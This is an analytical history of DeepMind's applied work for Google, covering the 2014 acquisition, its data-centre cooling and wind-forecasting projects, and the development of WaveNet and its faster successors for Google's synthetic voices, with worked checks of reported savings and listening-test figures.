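# DeepMind's product work for Google before and after ChatGPT

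## What Google bought in 2014 and how DeepMind was organised

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory, in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014. DeepMind's declared goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. It became famous in 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat a champion of the board game Go. Over the same years, its staff also adapted research for Google to use in data centres, synthetic voices, phones and apps. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI research group in California, to form Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. Hassabis ran the laboratory and then the merged unit until 2026, when he became chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis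 Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*.

### The founders and "solving intelligence"

Hassabis came to AI through games and neuroscience. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 profile for *1843* magazine, relies mostly on anonymous insiders. It describes Hassabis as a chess prodigy who wrote the hit videogame Theme Park as a teenager, ran his own game studio until 2005 and then took a doctorate at University College London (UCL) on memory and imagination. Legg, a New Zealander with a doctorate from a Swiss university, met him when both were postdoctoral researchers at UCL. Suleyman had known Hassabis since Hassabis was at school.

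DeepMind's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis explained some of the technical thinking behind this at a conference near San Francisco in August 2010. He argued that researchers had tried two routes to AGI. Some wrote the rules for a thinking machine by hand, but the rules never captured enough. Others tried to copy the brain's physical wiring, which he thought was the wrong level to work at. He proposed instead to write software that taught itself using the brain's general methods. One such method was replay, in which the brain reruns experiences during sleep and draws general principles from them.

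DeepMind concentrated on reinforcement learning, a technique that works in a loop. A program starts with almost no information about its surroundings. It tries an action, registers what changes, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it did. It then adjusts its neural network (the layered mathematical function that picks its actions) to make actions that led to reward more likely, and the loop repeats. In a December 2013 conference paper, DeepMind's researchers applied this technique to Atari games such as Pong and Space Invaders. The program worked only from the pixels on the screen and learned to beat human players at some of the games.

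A method like this needs a lot of compute, the processing capacity for training and running AI models, because the program has to repeat the loop so many times. AlphaGo needed the equivalent of thousands of years of human play, according to Hodson. Somebody also has to supply the reward, and most real problems have nothing as simple as a game's score. What a program learns from a score can also be brittle. If the bat in the Atari game Breakout is raised slightly, the trained program fails until it has been through thousands more rounds. Anyone who wanted to use DeepMind's research in a Google product would have to deal with these difficulties.

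### Why Hassabis sold

DeepMind's early funding came to about £2m, of which the investor Peter Thiel put in £1.4m. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream for him, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*. By the post's summary of Mallaby's account, money was getting tight and Hassabis disliked spending time on fundraising. In Hodson's account, however, DeepMind had plenty of cash and Hassabis had sketched out a plan to pay for research by designing games.

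Both can be right. DeepMind had 75 employees at the time of the sale, according to eWeek's *Google Adds Yet Another AI Acquisition in UK’s DeepMind*. A company of that size can cover its salaries for a while and still be unable to pay for the processors its method will need in five years.

Hassabis's own explanation fits that reading. In an interview for Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), he said that he cared about the mission and not the money, that he knew he was in some ways underselling, and that he chose Google mostly for its "enormous compute power". He was speaking twelve years later as the head of Google's AI unit, so he had reasons to tell it that way, but the terms of the deal also support his account. Hodson reports that Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating those terms, which would keep DeepMind a separate entity while letting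 it draw on Google's cash and computers. The founders also sought legal limits on Google's control of their technology.

Facebook also bid for DeepMind and offered more money than Google, according to both Fortune and the LessWrong post. Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to consider AI more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), a notice from Legg's old university, cites analysts who told the *Financial Times* that Google had offered the better terms. These accounts may both be right, since the better terms could have included autonomy and compute. Elon Musk also tried to buy the company, but it was doubtful that he could raise enough without Thiel's support. In 2014 nobody had shown that an independent laboratory could raise the money, though the *Book review* post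 adds that OpenAI and Anthropic later did so with difficulty.

Google never gave an official price, and Reuters reported that its spokesman declined to comment (Oreskovic and Roumeliotis, 2014). Figures in the press ranged from $400m in eWeek to £400m (about $660m) in City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal*. Those two differ only in the currency sign, so one may be a mistake. Hodson put the price at $600m.

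Whatever the price, Google acquired very little existing business. DeepMind's website listed simulations, e-commerce and games as uses for its algorithms. *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) quoted the news site Re/code, which called the purchase in large part an acquisition of talent and said that Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, had led it himself. City A.M. suggested that Google might eventually use the research in its search engine.

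### Google Brain, which already served the products

Google had its own AI team, Google Brain, so it did not depend on DeepMind to put AI into its products. Brain began in 2011 as a part-time experiment by Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, with the Stanford computer scientist Andrew Ng and the neuroscientist Greg Corrado. It was funded by X, Google's experimental laboratory. In the team's best-known early result, a neural network running on 16,000 processors developed an internal pattern that responded to cats' faces after training on unlabelled images from 10 million YouTube videos. According to *Brain*, X's page on the project, the aim was to get this technology out of the lab and into everyday products much faster. The team moved from X into Google proper in late 2012, and X says its technology contributed to Google Translate, Android's speech recognition, photo search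 and YouTube's recommendations.

*The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016) followed one of these projects from inside Google. Early in 2016, Dean and Corrado proposed to Macduff Hughes, the director of Google Translate, that a neural network replace his system. Hundreds of engineers had worked on that system for ten years. It translated a sentence one fragment at a time and kept nothing from one fragment to the next, whereas the new software would take in whole sentences. Hughes guessed that the change would take three years.

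A month later the two teams ran an English-to-French trial. The neural network beat the old system by seven points on BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. Specialists then considered a gain of two points outstanding. Hughes suspended all work on the old system. The neural team grew from three people to more than thirty by April and got 2,000 extra graphics processors for training. The conversion took nine months. Mike Schuster, who led the work, told Lewis-Kraus that "launching is more important than publishing" and had no regrets about letting the Chinese company Baidu publish similar results first.

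Brain researchers rebuilt Translate alongside the product's own engineers, and the problems they solved were research problems, so there was little point in asking whether such a job counted as research or service. People inside Google typically saw DeepMind differently, as a group working on ideas that might have no direct use in the company's products, as Fortune (2023) noted when it covered the merger. The difference was one of degree, though. Brain also ran open-ended projects, including one on machine-made art and music, and DeepMind had people working on Google's products long before 2023.

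### The research and applied divisions

DeepMind had separate divisions for research, which pursued AGI, and for applied work. The applied division, under Suleyman, built things for use outside the laboratory. By the end of 2016 it had worked on the energy consumption of Google's data centres and on patient care with Britain's National Health Service (NHS).

That December, Bloomberg reported that DeepMind had 350 employees, a quarter of them in Applied, according to Li's *DeepMind expands to US with ‘Applied’ team focusing on improving Google products*. Silicon UK's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Makes First Moves Into US* put the total nearer 400. With 350 employees, Applied would have had just under 90 people and the rest of DeepMind about 260.

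By these rough numbers, less than a quarter of the staff worked on Google's products, since some of the applied staff were working for NHS hospitals. Product work may have taken some resources from the research division, but by then the division had about 260 people, more than three times as many as the entire company Google had bought three years earlier.

Bloomberg's story started from a DeepMind advertisement for an "applied research scientist" to work at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. The recruit would be the first of "a couple dozen" people on DeepMind's first team outside London. The advertisement named Google Play (the app store for Android phones), Ads and Shopping as fields of work. According to Silicon UK, the recruits were to make reinforcement learning more usable on real-world problems. The products suit the method fairly well because shops and advertising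 systems count clicks and purchases, which can serve as a score, much like points in a game.

A DeepMind spokesperson told Business Insider that the team would "bridge the gap" between Google and London, which worked in different time zones. According to the article, which Pulse Nigeria carried, DeepMind's researchers were already helping Google's engineers build AI into all three of the advertised products. DeepMind does not seem to have considered the team a research office, since it called the office it opened in Edmonton, Canada, in 2017 its "first research office outside the UK".

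Google Brain had offices on the same campus and much the same brief. Li remarked on the overlap, and Silicon UK expected the newcomers to have to compete with Brain's researchers. The overlap raises the question of who wanted the team. The advertisement and the spokesperson both presented it as DeepMind's own idea, a way of bringing its breakthroughs to Google's users, but DeepMind would probably have said the same if someone at Google had pressured it to set up the team.

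### Three ways to obtain product work

A product obligation is work that a laboratory must do for the products of its parent or partner. A parent company can create one through direct management, a contract, or its control of money and compute.

Under direct management, an executive above the laboratory assigns its staff to a product and can replace a director who refuses. The signs are reporting lines and occasional reorganisations that the laboratory did not ask for.

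A contract for services is closer to an ordinary sale. Another part of the company pays the laboratory for a defined piece of work, and the laboratory records the payment as income. The laboratory's leaders can negotiate the terms or turn the work down.

A parent company that controls a laboratory's money and compute can influence its work without giving instructions. The laboratory's leaders know that the parent decides how much cash and how many processors they will get, so they look for ways to be useful. This is the hardest of these arrangements to detect from outside, because the resulting work looks voluntary. Hodson described something like this in 2019, writing that DeepMind timed and managed its announcements partly to show its worth to the people above it, at a time when Alphabet's chief financial officer, Ruth Porat, was taking an interest in loss-making subsidiaries and AI researchers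 wondered privately whether DeepMind would be next.

Google controlled DeepMind's money and compute from the day of the purchase. It was the sole shareholder, and Hassabis had sold the company to get access to Google's cash and processors.

City A.M. reported in January 2014 that DeepMind would answer to Jeff Dean, with Alan Eustace, a senior vice-president, above him. Dean led Google Brain, so this arrangement would have fit poorly with the separate entity that Hassabis had negotiated. It does not seem to have constrained DeepMind much. Five years later, Hodson judged that Larry Page was the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss, and that Google had so far interfered little, with the recent and worrying exception of DeepMind's health-care work.

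DeepMind was charging other Alphabet companies for its services by 2017, when it billed them £54m. City A.M.'s account of the 2014 deal mentions no such charges, so they may have begun after the acquisition.

The question for this history is whether product work took people and compute away from AGI research or paid for it. The answer depends on what would have happened without the product work. Suppose an engineer in Mountain View spent 2017 on recommendations for Google Play. If that engineer would otherwise have been working on AGI in London, the product work displaced research. If Google would have funded the post only for product work, it displaced nothing. And if the results helped persuade Alphabet's executives to keep covering DeepMind's losses, the engineer was helping to pay for the research in London. All of this could be true of different people in the same year, and a laboratory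 that lost staff to products could still end up with more researchers than it would have had on its own.

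## Data-centre cooling, 2016 to 2022

In July 2016 DeepMind announced that its software had cut the energy used for cooling at a Google data centre by 40%. The servers in Google's data centres, which run Search, Gmail and YouTube, give off a lot of heat. Business Insider (2016) wrote that DeepMind's board-game programs and health apps had not made or saved Google any money, but that this project would. The idea came from a Google engineer who had already built a neural network for much the same job.

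### Jim Gao's model

Jim Gao was a mechanical engineer who helped Google design and run its data centres. In 2013 he took an online course in machine learning and started applying it to the centres' sensor records. Joe Kava, who ran the data centres, called this a "20 percent project", meaning work that Google staff do outside their official job (Kava, 2014, *Better data centers through machine learning*).

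Gao wanted to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the standard measure of how much electricity a data centre spends on things other than computing:

PUE = total energy used by the building ÷ energy used by the computing equipment

At a PUE of 1, all the electricity would go to the computers. Anything above 1 is overhead, including cooling and electrical losses. Google's average PUE fell from 1.21 in 2008 to 1.12 in 2013, but progress had slowed because Google had already taken most of the well-known measures.

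Gao's *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization* described a neural network with 19 inputs, including the servers' electrical load, the weather, and the number of pumps and chillers (large refrigeration machines that cool water) running. He trained it on about two years of readings, taken every five minutes. On readings he had held back, its predictions of PUE were off by 0.004 on average. This test was easier than it sounds because Gao shuffled the readings before dividing them, so many of the test readings came from within minutes of a training reading.

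The model was still useful because an engineer could change one input, hold the others fixed and see how the predicted PUE changed. It predicted that supplying water 3°F warmer would lower PUE by about 0.005, and three weeks of operation confirmed this for the periods when the chillers were off. When Google had to reroute about 40% of one site's server traffic for several days, the team used the model and local expertise to find settings that lowered PUE by about 0.02. But somebody still had to think of the settings to try. The Register (2014) also pointed out that Google was not the first to use neural networks in this area.

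### What DeepMind added in 2016

After watching AlphaGo's match in 2016, Gao emailed Suleyman, the head of DeepMind's applied division. Gao recalled in the Sequoia Capital podcast *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning* that his subject line asked whether reinforcement learning plus data centres equalled "awesome". He argued that running a data centre was also a game, with a score to improve, controls to move and rules to obey. Two weeks later Suleyman was in Mountain View with a team from DeepMind.

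Google asked for this work only in the sense that Gao, a Google employee, suggested it. He had no authority over DeepMind, and Suleyman seems to have been keen. Google's data-centre engineers were sceptical at first, according to The Energyst.

Evans and Gao (2016) explained the system in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*. Richard Evans worked at DeepMind, and Gao was still on Google's data-centre team. They trained several neural networks, together called an ensemble, on historical readings of temperatures, power, pump speeds and control settings from thousands of sensors. This ensemble predicted average future PUE, and two more predicted the data centre's temperature and pressure over the next hour.

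The system used the PUE networks to find settings that should use little energy. It then simulated those settings with the temperature and pressure networks, so that it would not recommend any that took the building outside its operating limits.

Cooling is difficult to optimise because there are so many possible settings. Gao gives the example of a plant with ten machines that have ten settings each, which allows ten billion combinations. Manual operation and fixed rules cover only a tiny fraction of them, so there may be much better combinations that nobody has tried.

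In the 2016 trials, people carried out the recommendations by hand. Gao remembers looking at the first recommendations with the operators at a site in Iowa and thinking that the system had learned the wrong thing. They tried the recommendations anyway, and energy use dropped. Hassabis told Bloomberg that the system "controls about 120 variables", in a story that Data Center Knowledge republished as *Google Cuts Its Giant Electricity Bill With DeepMind-Powered AI* (2016). If Gao is right, the system recommended settings for those variables rather than controlling them.

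Evans and Gao reported a test on one live data centre, though Gao later said that the pilot covered "a couple of" data centres. Their graph of a typical day showed PUE falling when the recommendations were switched on and rising again when they were switched off. Evans and Gao said that the system consistently cut the energy used for cooling by 40%, which reduced PUE overhead by 15%, and that it produced the site's lowest PUE ever.

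### What a 15% cut in overhead amounts to

The 40% and 15% figures are two measures of the same saving. If cutting cooling energy by 40% lowers overhead by 15%, then cooling made up 37.5% of the overhead (0.15 ÷ 0.40).

Evans and Gao did not state the test site's PUE. If it was 1.12, Google's average in 2013, the building used another 12 units of electricity for every 100 that went to the computers, and 4.5 of those 12 went on cooling. Cutting the cooling electricity by 40% would save 1.8 units and lower the total from 112 to 110.2. The PUE would fall to about 1.10, and the building would use about 1.6% less electricity.

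That is a good result for a software change, but many reports exaggerated it about tenfold. Business Insider wrote that DeepMind's system would ultimately cut the data centres' overall electricity consumption by 15%, and ITPro's *Google cuts datacentre energy use thanks to AI* made the same mistake. At a PUE of 1.12, all the overhead is less than 11% of the building's electricity, so Google could not have saved 15% even by eliminating it. The Energyst and Data Center Knowledge reported a 15% improvement in PUE itself. That would lower it from 1.12 to 0.95, which is impossible because a building cannot use less energy than the computers inside it.

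Others besides journalists blurred the difference between overhead and total energy use. Priestley's *Google uses DeepMind AI for Autonomous Data Centre Cooling* attributes to Suleyman a projected 15% reduction in the energy used by Google's entire fleet of data centres. Hassabis was more careful and spoke of saving several percentage points of the data centres' power. Even that looks generous. A 15% cut in overhead saves 3% of a building's electricity only if its PUE starts at 1.25, which is worse than Google's average in 2008.

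### Automatic control in 2018

The operators liked the savings, but Gao says they got tired of checking their email every 15 minutes for instructions. They asked whether the system could make the changes itself, and Suleyman and Kava decided to try it. It wasn't obvious that anyone could safely run heavy machinery from the cloud. Gao describes standing beside a chiller the size of a bus as it started up after a colleague pressed a few keys on a laptop.

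Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, described the new system, which by then ran in multiple Google data centres. It repeated the following cycle every five minutes:

1. The data centre sent a snapshot of its cooling system, from thousands of sensors, to the cloud.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
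3. The system discarded any combination that broke a safety limit or whose effects it could not predict with confidence. Of the rest, it chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The data centre's own control system checked the chosen settings against a separate set of limits and then applied them.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Two of them, the confidence test and the double check of the limits, are part of the cycle. The system also monitored continuously for violations and, if it found one, switched gradually to a neutral state to avoid sudden changes to the equipment. The cloud software communicated constantly with the building. The old rule-based controls remained as a backup, and operators could overrule the AI or turn it off at any time.

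At launch the system was 12% better than the historical baseline, and about nine months later it was around 30% better. The 2018 figure is an average measured in kilowatts per ton of cooling, the electricity needed to remove a given amount of heat, whereas the 2016 figure was for cooling energy in a test, so the two don't show that the 2016 system was better. Google had also restricted the newer, automatic system to a narrower range of settings, giving up some savings for safety. If cooling was again 37.5% of overhead and PUE was 1.12, a 30% saving on cooling would lower the building's total consumption by about 1.2%.

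Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement over time to more data, and the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. But their graph shows a trailing twelve-month figure for a system that had been in control for less than a year. They don't explain how they handled the early months, so some of the improvement may come from how they calculated the average.

### Trials in two commercial buildings

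The best evidence that this approach works comes from outside Google. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a related system, BCOOLER, conducted with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building-management systems. The two test sites were a chiller plant serving several buildings on a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

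BCOOLER used an ensemble of ten neural networks, which Luo and colleagues retrained every day. Every five minutes it generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, all of which obeyed fixed limits on the equipment. For each combination, the networks predicted energy use and 24 other quantities that had to stay within bounds, such as water temperatures. The ten networks gave somewhat different answers, and BCOOLER used the spread (the standard deviation) as a measure of its uncertainty. It threw out any combination for which the average prediction plus the spread crossed a limit. It then usually chose the combination with the lowest value of

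predicted energy use + spread

which favours settings whose effects are well understood. In 5% of cases it subtracted the spread instead and picked at random, with a bias towards the best scores. This made it try promising settings that it knew less about, and so gave it new data. If no combination survived, Trane's ordinary rule-based controller took over.

BCOOLER and Trane's controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues excluded data from the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than Trane's controller at the university and 13% less at the commercial complex, and it kept within the comfort limits about as well.

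These savings are much smaller than 30% or 40%, but they came from a much fairer comparison. Trane had tuned its controller before the trials, so Luo and colleagues expect BCOOLER to save more at an average plant. But it saved less in hot weather and when demand was high, because the machines were running near full capacity, leaving it fewer options. The evidence comes from only two sites, and the companies that built the system measured the results.

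### What it was worth to Google

Suleyman could not tell Business Insider how much money Google would save. The publication guessed that it might be tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bloomberg reached a similar figure by assuming a 10% saving over several years.

Going by Bloomberg's own numbers, the savings were probably much smaller. Google used about 4.4 million megawatt-hours of electricity in 2014, and American companies typically paid $25 to $40 per megawatt-hour. If all of it had gone to data centres and each had saved 1.6%, Google would have saved between $1.8m and $2.8m a year, a tiny fraction of what it had paid for DeepMind. The savings would have grown with Google's electricity use, but in 2016 the project was probably worth more to DeepMind, as proof that it could be useful, than the savings were to Google.

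Nobody outside the companies has measured the savings in Google's data centres, and Google has not published enough for anyone to check them. Evans and Gao promised a publication explaining the method, but six years later Luo and colleagues cited the 2018 blog post for the data-centre system. Google planned to have the software in all 16 of its data centres by the end of 2016, according to Business Insider, but there is no public record of how many sites used it, or for how long.

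Google reported that its average PUE fell from 1.12 in 2013 to 1.10 in 2021, which is about the fall that would be expected from the worked example if every site had made the full saving. But Google also opened new data centres and improved old ones over those years, and it does not attribute any part of the fall to AI. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* puts the average at 1.09 in 2026.

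DeepMind's work on wind power has a similar problem. In 2018 it began forecasting the output of 700 megawatts of wind capacity in the central United States (DeepMind, 2019). A neural network trained on weather forecasts and past turbine data predicted output 36 hours ahead, and the system recommended how much power to promise the grid for each hour of the next day. Power promised in advance is often worth more, and Google said the system raised the value of its wind energy by roughly 20%. But the comparison was with making no time-based promises at all (9to5Google, 2019), so an ordinary forecast might have captured much of the gain.

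### What DeepMind learned from it

In 2016, Evans and Gao called their algorithm a general-purpose framework and suggested using it in power plants and factories. That generality would have made cooling a good test for a laboratory that wanted to build general intelligence. But by 2022, Luo and colleagues had found that no off-the-shelf reinforcement learning algorithm worked without significant changes, many of which relied on detailed knowledge of cooling equipment.

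Luo and colleagues had one problem that matters beyond cooling. When they trained the networks on Trane's historical records, the predictions barely changed when the settings changed. Trane's controller followed fixed rules and hardly ever varied some of its settings, so the networks could not learn from the records what those settings did. They could predict energy use well from the weather and the state of the plant alone, but such predictions were useless for choosing better settings. Luo and colleagues dealt with this by cutting the number of inputs and testing the networks against relationships that engineers already knew. They also trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, even though they had about ten times as much from Trane's controller. They took some decisions away from the networks altogether, and used a hand-written rule to choose how many chillers to run.

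This difficulty can affect any system that learns from records of somebody else's decisions, so the finding has some value for general research. But researchers already knew about the dangers of learning from old data, and earlier papers had used ensembles to measure uncertainty. The project mostly applied existing research ideas and added a careful list of practical obstacles.

It is unclear whether the data-centre systems used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count them as examples without a public primary source that rules out predictive control, in which a controller forecasts the results of its options and picks the best. The 2016 system, as Evans and Gao described it, closely matches predictive control. There is stronger evidence that the 2018 system used reinforcement learning, because Luo and colleagues say its algorithm was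 similar to that of BCOOLER, which experimented and learned from the results.

The project used few of DeepMind's staff. Gao moved to DeepMind, which had several hundred employees, and led an energy team of 14, according to GeekWire. One of his colleagues was Vedavyas Panneershelvam, an engineer from the original AlphaGo project. By Gao's account, Panneershelvam was looking for his next project after AlphaGo and Gao talked him into this one, so it did not clearly take him away from other work.

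Both men later left to found Phaidra, which sells AI control systems to industrial plants. Gao said that turning a technology into a product took a hundred or a thousand times more work than inventing it, and that they had to leave DeepMind to do that work. He would have had less reason to leave if product work had already taken over the laboratory.

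## WaveNet and Google's synthetic voices, 2016 to 2020

WaveNet, a neural network that generates speech, grew out of DeepMind's own research on images, whereas the cooling project started with an email from a Google engineer. DeepMind announced WaveNet in September 2016. By October 2017 Google was using it for the voice of the Google Assistant, the software that answers spoken questions on its phones and speakers. The researchers published both the original method and the changes that made it fast enough for a product, so who did what is clearer than in the data centre work.

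### Recorded fragments and vocoders

Most speech software at the time was concatenative, meaning that it joined pieces of recorded speech into new sentences. A voice actor read aloud for many hours, and engineers split the recordings into tiny pieces for the software to use. Van den Oord and Walters explain in *WaveNet launches in the Google Assistant* (2017) that the speech could sound unnatural and that any change to the voice, such as a new emotion, required a new set of recordings.

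The main alternative was parametric synthesis. Every five milliseconds or so, a model predicted a few numbers describing the pitch and other properties of the sound, and a program called a vocoder turned them into audio. These voices were easier to alter and took up less storage, but they often sounded muffled.

WaveNet generates audio one sample at a time, without using fragments or a vocoder. Samples are the numbers that make up digital audio, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. WaveNet predicts each sample from the ones before it, producing 16,000 for each second of sound. In *WaveNet*, the announcement on DeepMind's website, van den Oord and Dieleman (2016) trace the idea to the laboratory's PixelRNN and PixelCNN models, which generated pictures one pixel at a time.

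### How WaveNet predicts a sound wave

The paper behind the announcement, van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues' *WaveNet* (2016), starts from this formula:

p(x) = ∏ p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x is a whole recording and x_t is the sample at step t. The probability of any recording is the product of the probabilities of its samples, each given all the samples before it. The network has to learn these individual probabilities.

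At each step, WaveNet outputs a probability for each of 256 possible values of the next audio sample. The computer draws one value at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the samples so far and runs the network again. To make WaveNet read text aloud, the researchers also gave it the speech sounds in the text, their position in each word, and the pitch. Without text, it produced fluent babble that included breathing noises.

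In practice the network uses only a limited window of past samples. Its layers are causal convolutions, which compute each output from a small group of inputs, none of them later than the output itself. Suppose every layer combines two inputs. If the two are always next to each other, each layer lengthens the window by one sample, and four layers cover only 5 samples. WaveNet's convolutions are also dilated, meaning that the gap between the two inputs doubles from layer to layer. With gaps of 1, 2, 4 and 8, four layers cover

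1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 16 samples.

Ten layers, with gaps up to 512, cover 1,024 samples. Without dilation that would take 1,023 layers.

Even so, 1,024 samples last only 64 milliseconds. The researchers repeated the pattern of layers, but in their text-to-speech experiments WaveNet still used only the previous 240 milliseconds of audio to predict each sample. That is too short to capture a sentence's intonation, so WaveNet sometimes stressed the wrong words. The researchers fixed this with a separate model that predicted the pitch only 200 times a second and so could cover much longer stretches of speech.

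### The listening tests

Van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues compared WaveNet with a concatenative and a parametric system in North American English and Mandarin Chinese. All three systems were built from recordings Google had used for its own voices, 24.6 hours in English and 34.8 in Mandarin. Paid native speakers, recruited online, rated the naturalness of single sentences from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) without knowing which system had produced them. The test used 100 sentences that were not in the training data, and eight people rated each sample. The researchers discarded about 40% of the ratings because the listeners had not worn headphones.

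| Average rating | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric | 3.67 | 3.79 |
| Concatenative | 3.86 | 3.47 |
| WaveNet | 4.21 | 4.08 |
| Human recordings | 4.55 | 4.21 |

WaveNet cut the gap in ratings between the best older system and human speech by 51% in English and 69% in Mandarin. Bloomberg described this in *Google’s AI Brainiacs Achieve Speech-Generation Breakthrough* (2016) as outperforming existing technology by 50%, but the ratings rose by 9% in English and 8% in Mandarin.

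In a second test, listeners heard the same sentence from two systems and chose the one they preferred. In English, 49% preferred WaveNet and 20% the concatenative system. The Mandarin result was weaker than the ratings suggest: 29% preferred WaveNet, 13% preferred the parametric system, and 58% had no preference. Without the separate pitch model, 23% preferred WaveNet and 25% the parametric system. This is not very surprising, because pitch distinguishes words in Mandarin, but it means that predicting raw audio was only part of what made the system good.

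### Why Google could not use it yet

WaveNet was quick to train because the whole recording was known in advance, so the computer could work on all the predictions at once. Generating speech was slower because each sample depended on the one before it, and the computer had to make thousands of predictions in a row for every second of sound.

Estimates of how long WaveNet took to generate speech vary widely. *WaveNet*, a later retrospective on DeepMind's website, gives a figure of hours per second of audio for early versions. *Deep Voice* (Arık, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2017) gives several minutes. The most useful figure is a benchmark from DeepMind's 2017 paper, in which an improved WaveNet produced 172 samples per second on a graphics processor. It needed 24,000 samples for each second of speech, so one second took about 140 seconds to generate. *WG-WaveNet* (2020), an outside comparison,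 lists a similar speed of 120 samples per second.

Much of WaveNet's delay came from starting each operation rather than from the arithmetic. Kalchbrenner, Elsen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Efficient Neural Audio Synthesis* that WaveNet needed at least 60 operations in sequence for each sample, and that starting each one on a graphics processor took 5 microseconds. This limited ordinary software to about 3,300 samples a second, however fast the processor could calculate.

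Baidu was also working on making WaveNet faster. In February 2017 Arık and colleagues there showed that a smaller variant could run faster than real time, with some loss of quality. Their best-sounding models were still slightly slower than real time.

### Parallel WaveNet

DeepMind's solution was to have the slow network train a fast one. Van den Oord, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Parallel WaveNet*, call the slow network the teacher and the fast one the student. The student starts from random noise, z, and turns it into audio:

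x_t = z_t · s_t + μ_t

The network computes the scale s_t and the shift μ_t from the earlier noise values, z_1 to z_{t−1}, without needing the earlier audio. The computer can draw all the noise at the start, so it can compute every sample of the sentence at the same time. The final version passed the result through four such networks, one after another.

A network like this is hard to train directly on recordings, because working out how probable it makes a given recording is a slow, step-by-step job. The teacher has the opposite strengths. It is slow to generate audio but can score a finished clip all at once. So the student generated a clip, the teacher scored it, and the training procedure adjusted the student to reduce

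D(P_S ‖ P_T) = H(P_S, P_T) − H(P_S)

where P_S and P_T are the student's and the teacher's probability distributions. The first term on the right is small when the teacher gives the student's clips a high probability. The second, the entropy, measures how varied the student's output is. D is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The entropy term keeps the student from learning to produce only the single most probable sound, which is close to silence. In a hiss, for example, each sample varies at random around zero, so the most probable value at every instant is zero, even though a string of zeros sounds nothing like a hiss.

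Even with this term, the student's speech did not sound natural. The researchers had to add a penalty for getting the loudness of different frequencies wrong, because without it the model's speech sounded like whispering. A second penalty, based on a network that recognises speech sounds, discouraged bad pronunciation. A third reduced background noise. This did not affect which system listeners preferred, but the researchers considered it important for a product.

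The student generated more than 500,000 samples per second, over 20 times faster than real time. Listeners gave both student and teacher an average of 4.41, against 4.19 for the concatenative system. WaveNet had scored 4.21 a year earlier. The researchers attribute the improvement to better audio, which went from 16,000 to 24,000 samples a second and from 8 to 16 bits per sample. But they also used 65 hours of recordings instead of 25, which may have helped.

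The gains were largest for voices with few recordings. A voice with 65 hours of speech improved by 0.22 points over the better of the two older methods, while one with 10 hours improved by 0.70, from 3.77 to 4.47. A single WaveNet could learn from several speakers at once, so a voice with little data could benefit from the others' recordings. This probably mattered more to Google, which wanted many voices in many languages, than a slightly better main voice.

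### From the Assistant to phone calls

On 4 October 2017 Google switched the Assistant's US English and Japanese voices to the new model. Van den Oord and Walters wrote that the model took 50 milliseconds to produce a second of speech and was the first product to run on Google's latest cloud system of TPUs, the company's own AI chips. In their test the main English voice scored 4.35, compared with 4.19 for the best alternative and 4.67 for human speech. It closed about a third of the gap between the best alternative and human speech, a smaller share than the research prototype had closed against the systems of 2016.

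The launch came the same week DeepMind's first reported revenue became public. BusinessTech's *Google’s new phone shows how a $400 million bet is starting to pay off* (2017) presented the Assistant's voice as a sign that the acquisition might start to make money.

Google began selling the technology to other companies in March 2018. In *Introducing Cloud Text-to-Speech powered by DeepMind WaveNet technology*, Aharon (2018) announced a service with 32 voices, some made with WaveNet, and named Cisco as a customer. The WaveNet voices scored 4.1 in US English, which Aharon described as over 20% better than the standard voices. The standard voices must therefore have scored about 3.4, far below the voices that WaveNet had replaced in the Assistant.

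In May Google added six more voices to the Assistant. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, said that a new voice had previously taken hundreds of hours in a studio and now took a few weeks, according to Android Police (2018). WaveNet also provided part of the voice for Duplex, a system that phones businesses to make appointments. Google Research's *Google Duplex* describes a mixture of methods, including the older concatenative one, which joins recorded fragments of speech, so WaveNet had not yet replaced that method everywhere.

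These systems all ran in data centres, but WaveRNN, which Kalchbrenner, Elsen and colleagues published in 2018, was small enough for a phone. It went back to generating samples one after another, but with 5 main operations per sample instead of 60. It also split each 16-bit sample into two 8-bit halves, which reduced the possible values at each prediction from 65,536 to 256. With processor-specific code, it generated audio at four times real-time speed. In 800 direct comparisons, listeners showed no significant preference between WaveRNN and WaveNet.

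To run the network on phones, the researchers removed about 95% of its connections. They estimated speeds of around 30,000 samples per second on one common phone processor, fast enough for real time, and around 20,000 on an older one, not quite fast enough. The phone version sounded worse than the full WaveRNN. In 800 ratings comparing the two, 273 favoured the full version and 71 favoured the phone version.

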